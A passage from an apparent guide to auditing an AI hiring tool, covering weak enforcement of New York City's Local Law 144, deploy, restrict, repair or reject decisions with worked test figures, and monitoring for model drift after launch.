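### What mandated audits have missed

The first version of the payroll system could probably pass the kind of audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires, because a ratio of 0.93 would look reassuring. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids calling these audits "bias audits" because they measure only one type of bias. The ratio would not show that the system changes 9% of its decisions when nothing has changed, or that it can't tell which of two applicants is better. Gaebler and colleagues add that the law doesn't require an employer to do anything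 if its audit finds a disparity.

The city also did little to check whether employers had done even this much. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. These possible breaches of the audit rules don't prove that any of the tools was biased.

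The department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also didn't routinely check whether companies had renewed their annual audits.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why it got so few complaints, to look for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

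A vendor's published audit can't replace an employer's own test. The employer should ask the vendor for the number of applications tested, the model version and the results of reruns with nothing changed, and be wary if the vendor has none.

### Deploy, restrict, repair or reject

The team compares each result with its pass mark. A good result on one test shouldn't make up for a bad one on another, because accuracy doesn't help a person who lost an interview over their name. Yashwant and colleagues' software classes each result as "pass", "investigate" or "fail" and also calculates a combined risk score, although they argue against judging fairness by a single number.

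| Decision | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The system meets every pass mark | The checklist works, and the interval for every main comparison lies within the limits |
| Restrict | One part or one kind of job passes, and the company can do without the rest | The checklist passes, but the comparisons of two applicants don't |
| Repair | The system fails for a reason the team can identify and change | Men's names lower the chance of advancing |
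| Reject | The system misses qualifications, fails again after a repair, or doesn't allow a proper test | The vendor won't disclose when the model changes |

Suppose the payroll system passes the checklist tests but does badly when it compares applicants. The model picks the better applicant in both orders in only 171 of 200 pairs (86%), and it calls a tie in both orders in only 148 of the 200 equal pairs (74%). The company drops the comparisons and has a manager choose among the applicants who advance, drawing lots when they are equal.

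To remove the name effect, the company replaces names with codes. It can't repeat the name test, because the two copies of each application would now differ only in their codes. Instead, the team varies a cue that remains in the résumé, such as membership of a men's or a women's sports club. It runs this test on the 1,200 old applications it had kept in reserve, because a repair might work on the first 400 only by chance.

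This time, 70 applications advance only with the women's club and 62 only with the men's. The gap is 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 2.2, within the 3-point limits. The company reruns the other checklist tests in case the codes have changed something else, and then puts the checklist into use.

### After launch

The main danger after launch is that the model changes without anyone noticing. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise remeasuring the rerun baseline whenever the model may have changed. The payroll company can keep 50 of the test applications and submit them every week. If 9% of decisions normally change, it should expect four or five changes. Ten or more would happen by chance only about once in 80 weeks, so that is a sensible point to stop and investigate. Eight changes would also be worth investigating if they all went from "advances" to "doesn't advance".

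The company should also track selection rates among real applicants, but monthly figures are too small to be reliable. Suppose 17 women and 16 men apply in March, and 10 women and 7 men advance. The adverse impact ratio is 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule. If one more man had advanced, it would have been 0.85. A company of this size should add up a whole year's figures. It can ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity on a voluntary form that neither the model nor the reviewer sees.

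The reviewer's corrections give an earlier warning. If she changes three "not met" entries in a month because the model misread the same kind of certificate, the team can search earlier applications for that certificate and reopen any the model got wrong. Complaints can also reveal errors, provided they reach the team. The team can easily copy the Comptroller's test calls by sending a complaint through the address given to applicants and checking who answers it and when.

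The company should repeat the full test before using the system with a new model version, different instructions, another kind of job, or new software for reading uploaded files. One named person should have the authority to switch the system off, and the reviewer should be able to process applications without it. Otherwise, when the provider retires the old model, the company may start using an untested one because applications are piling up.
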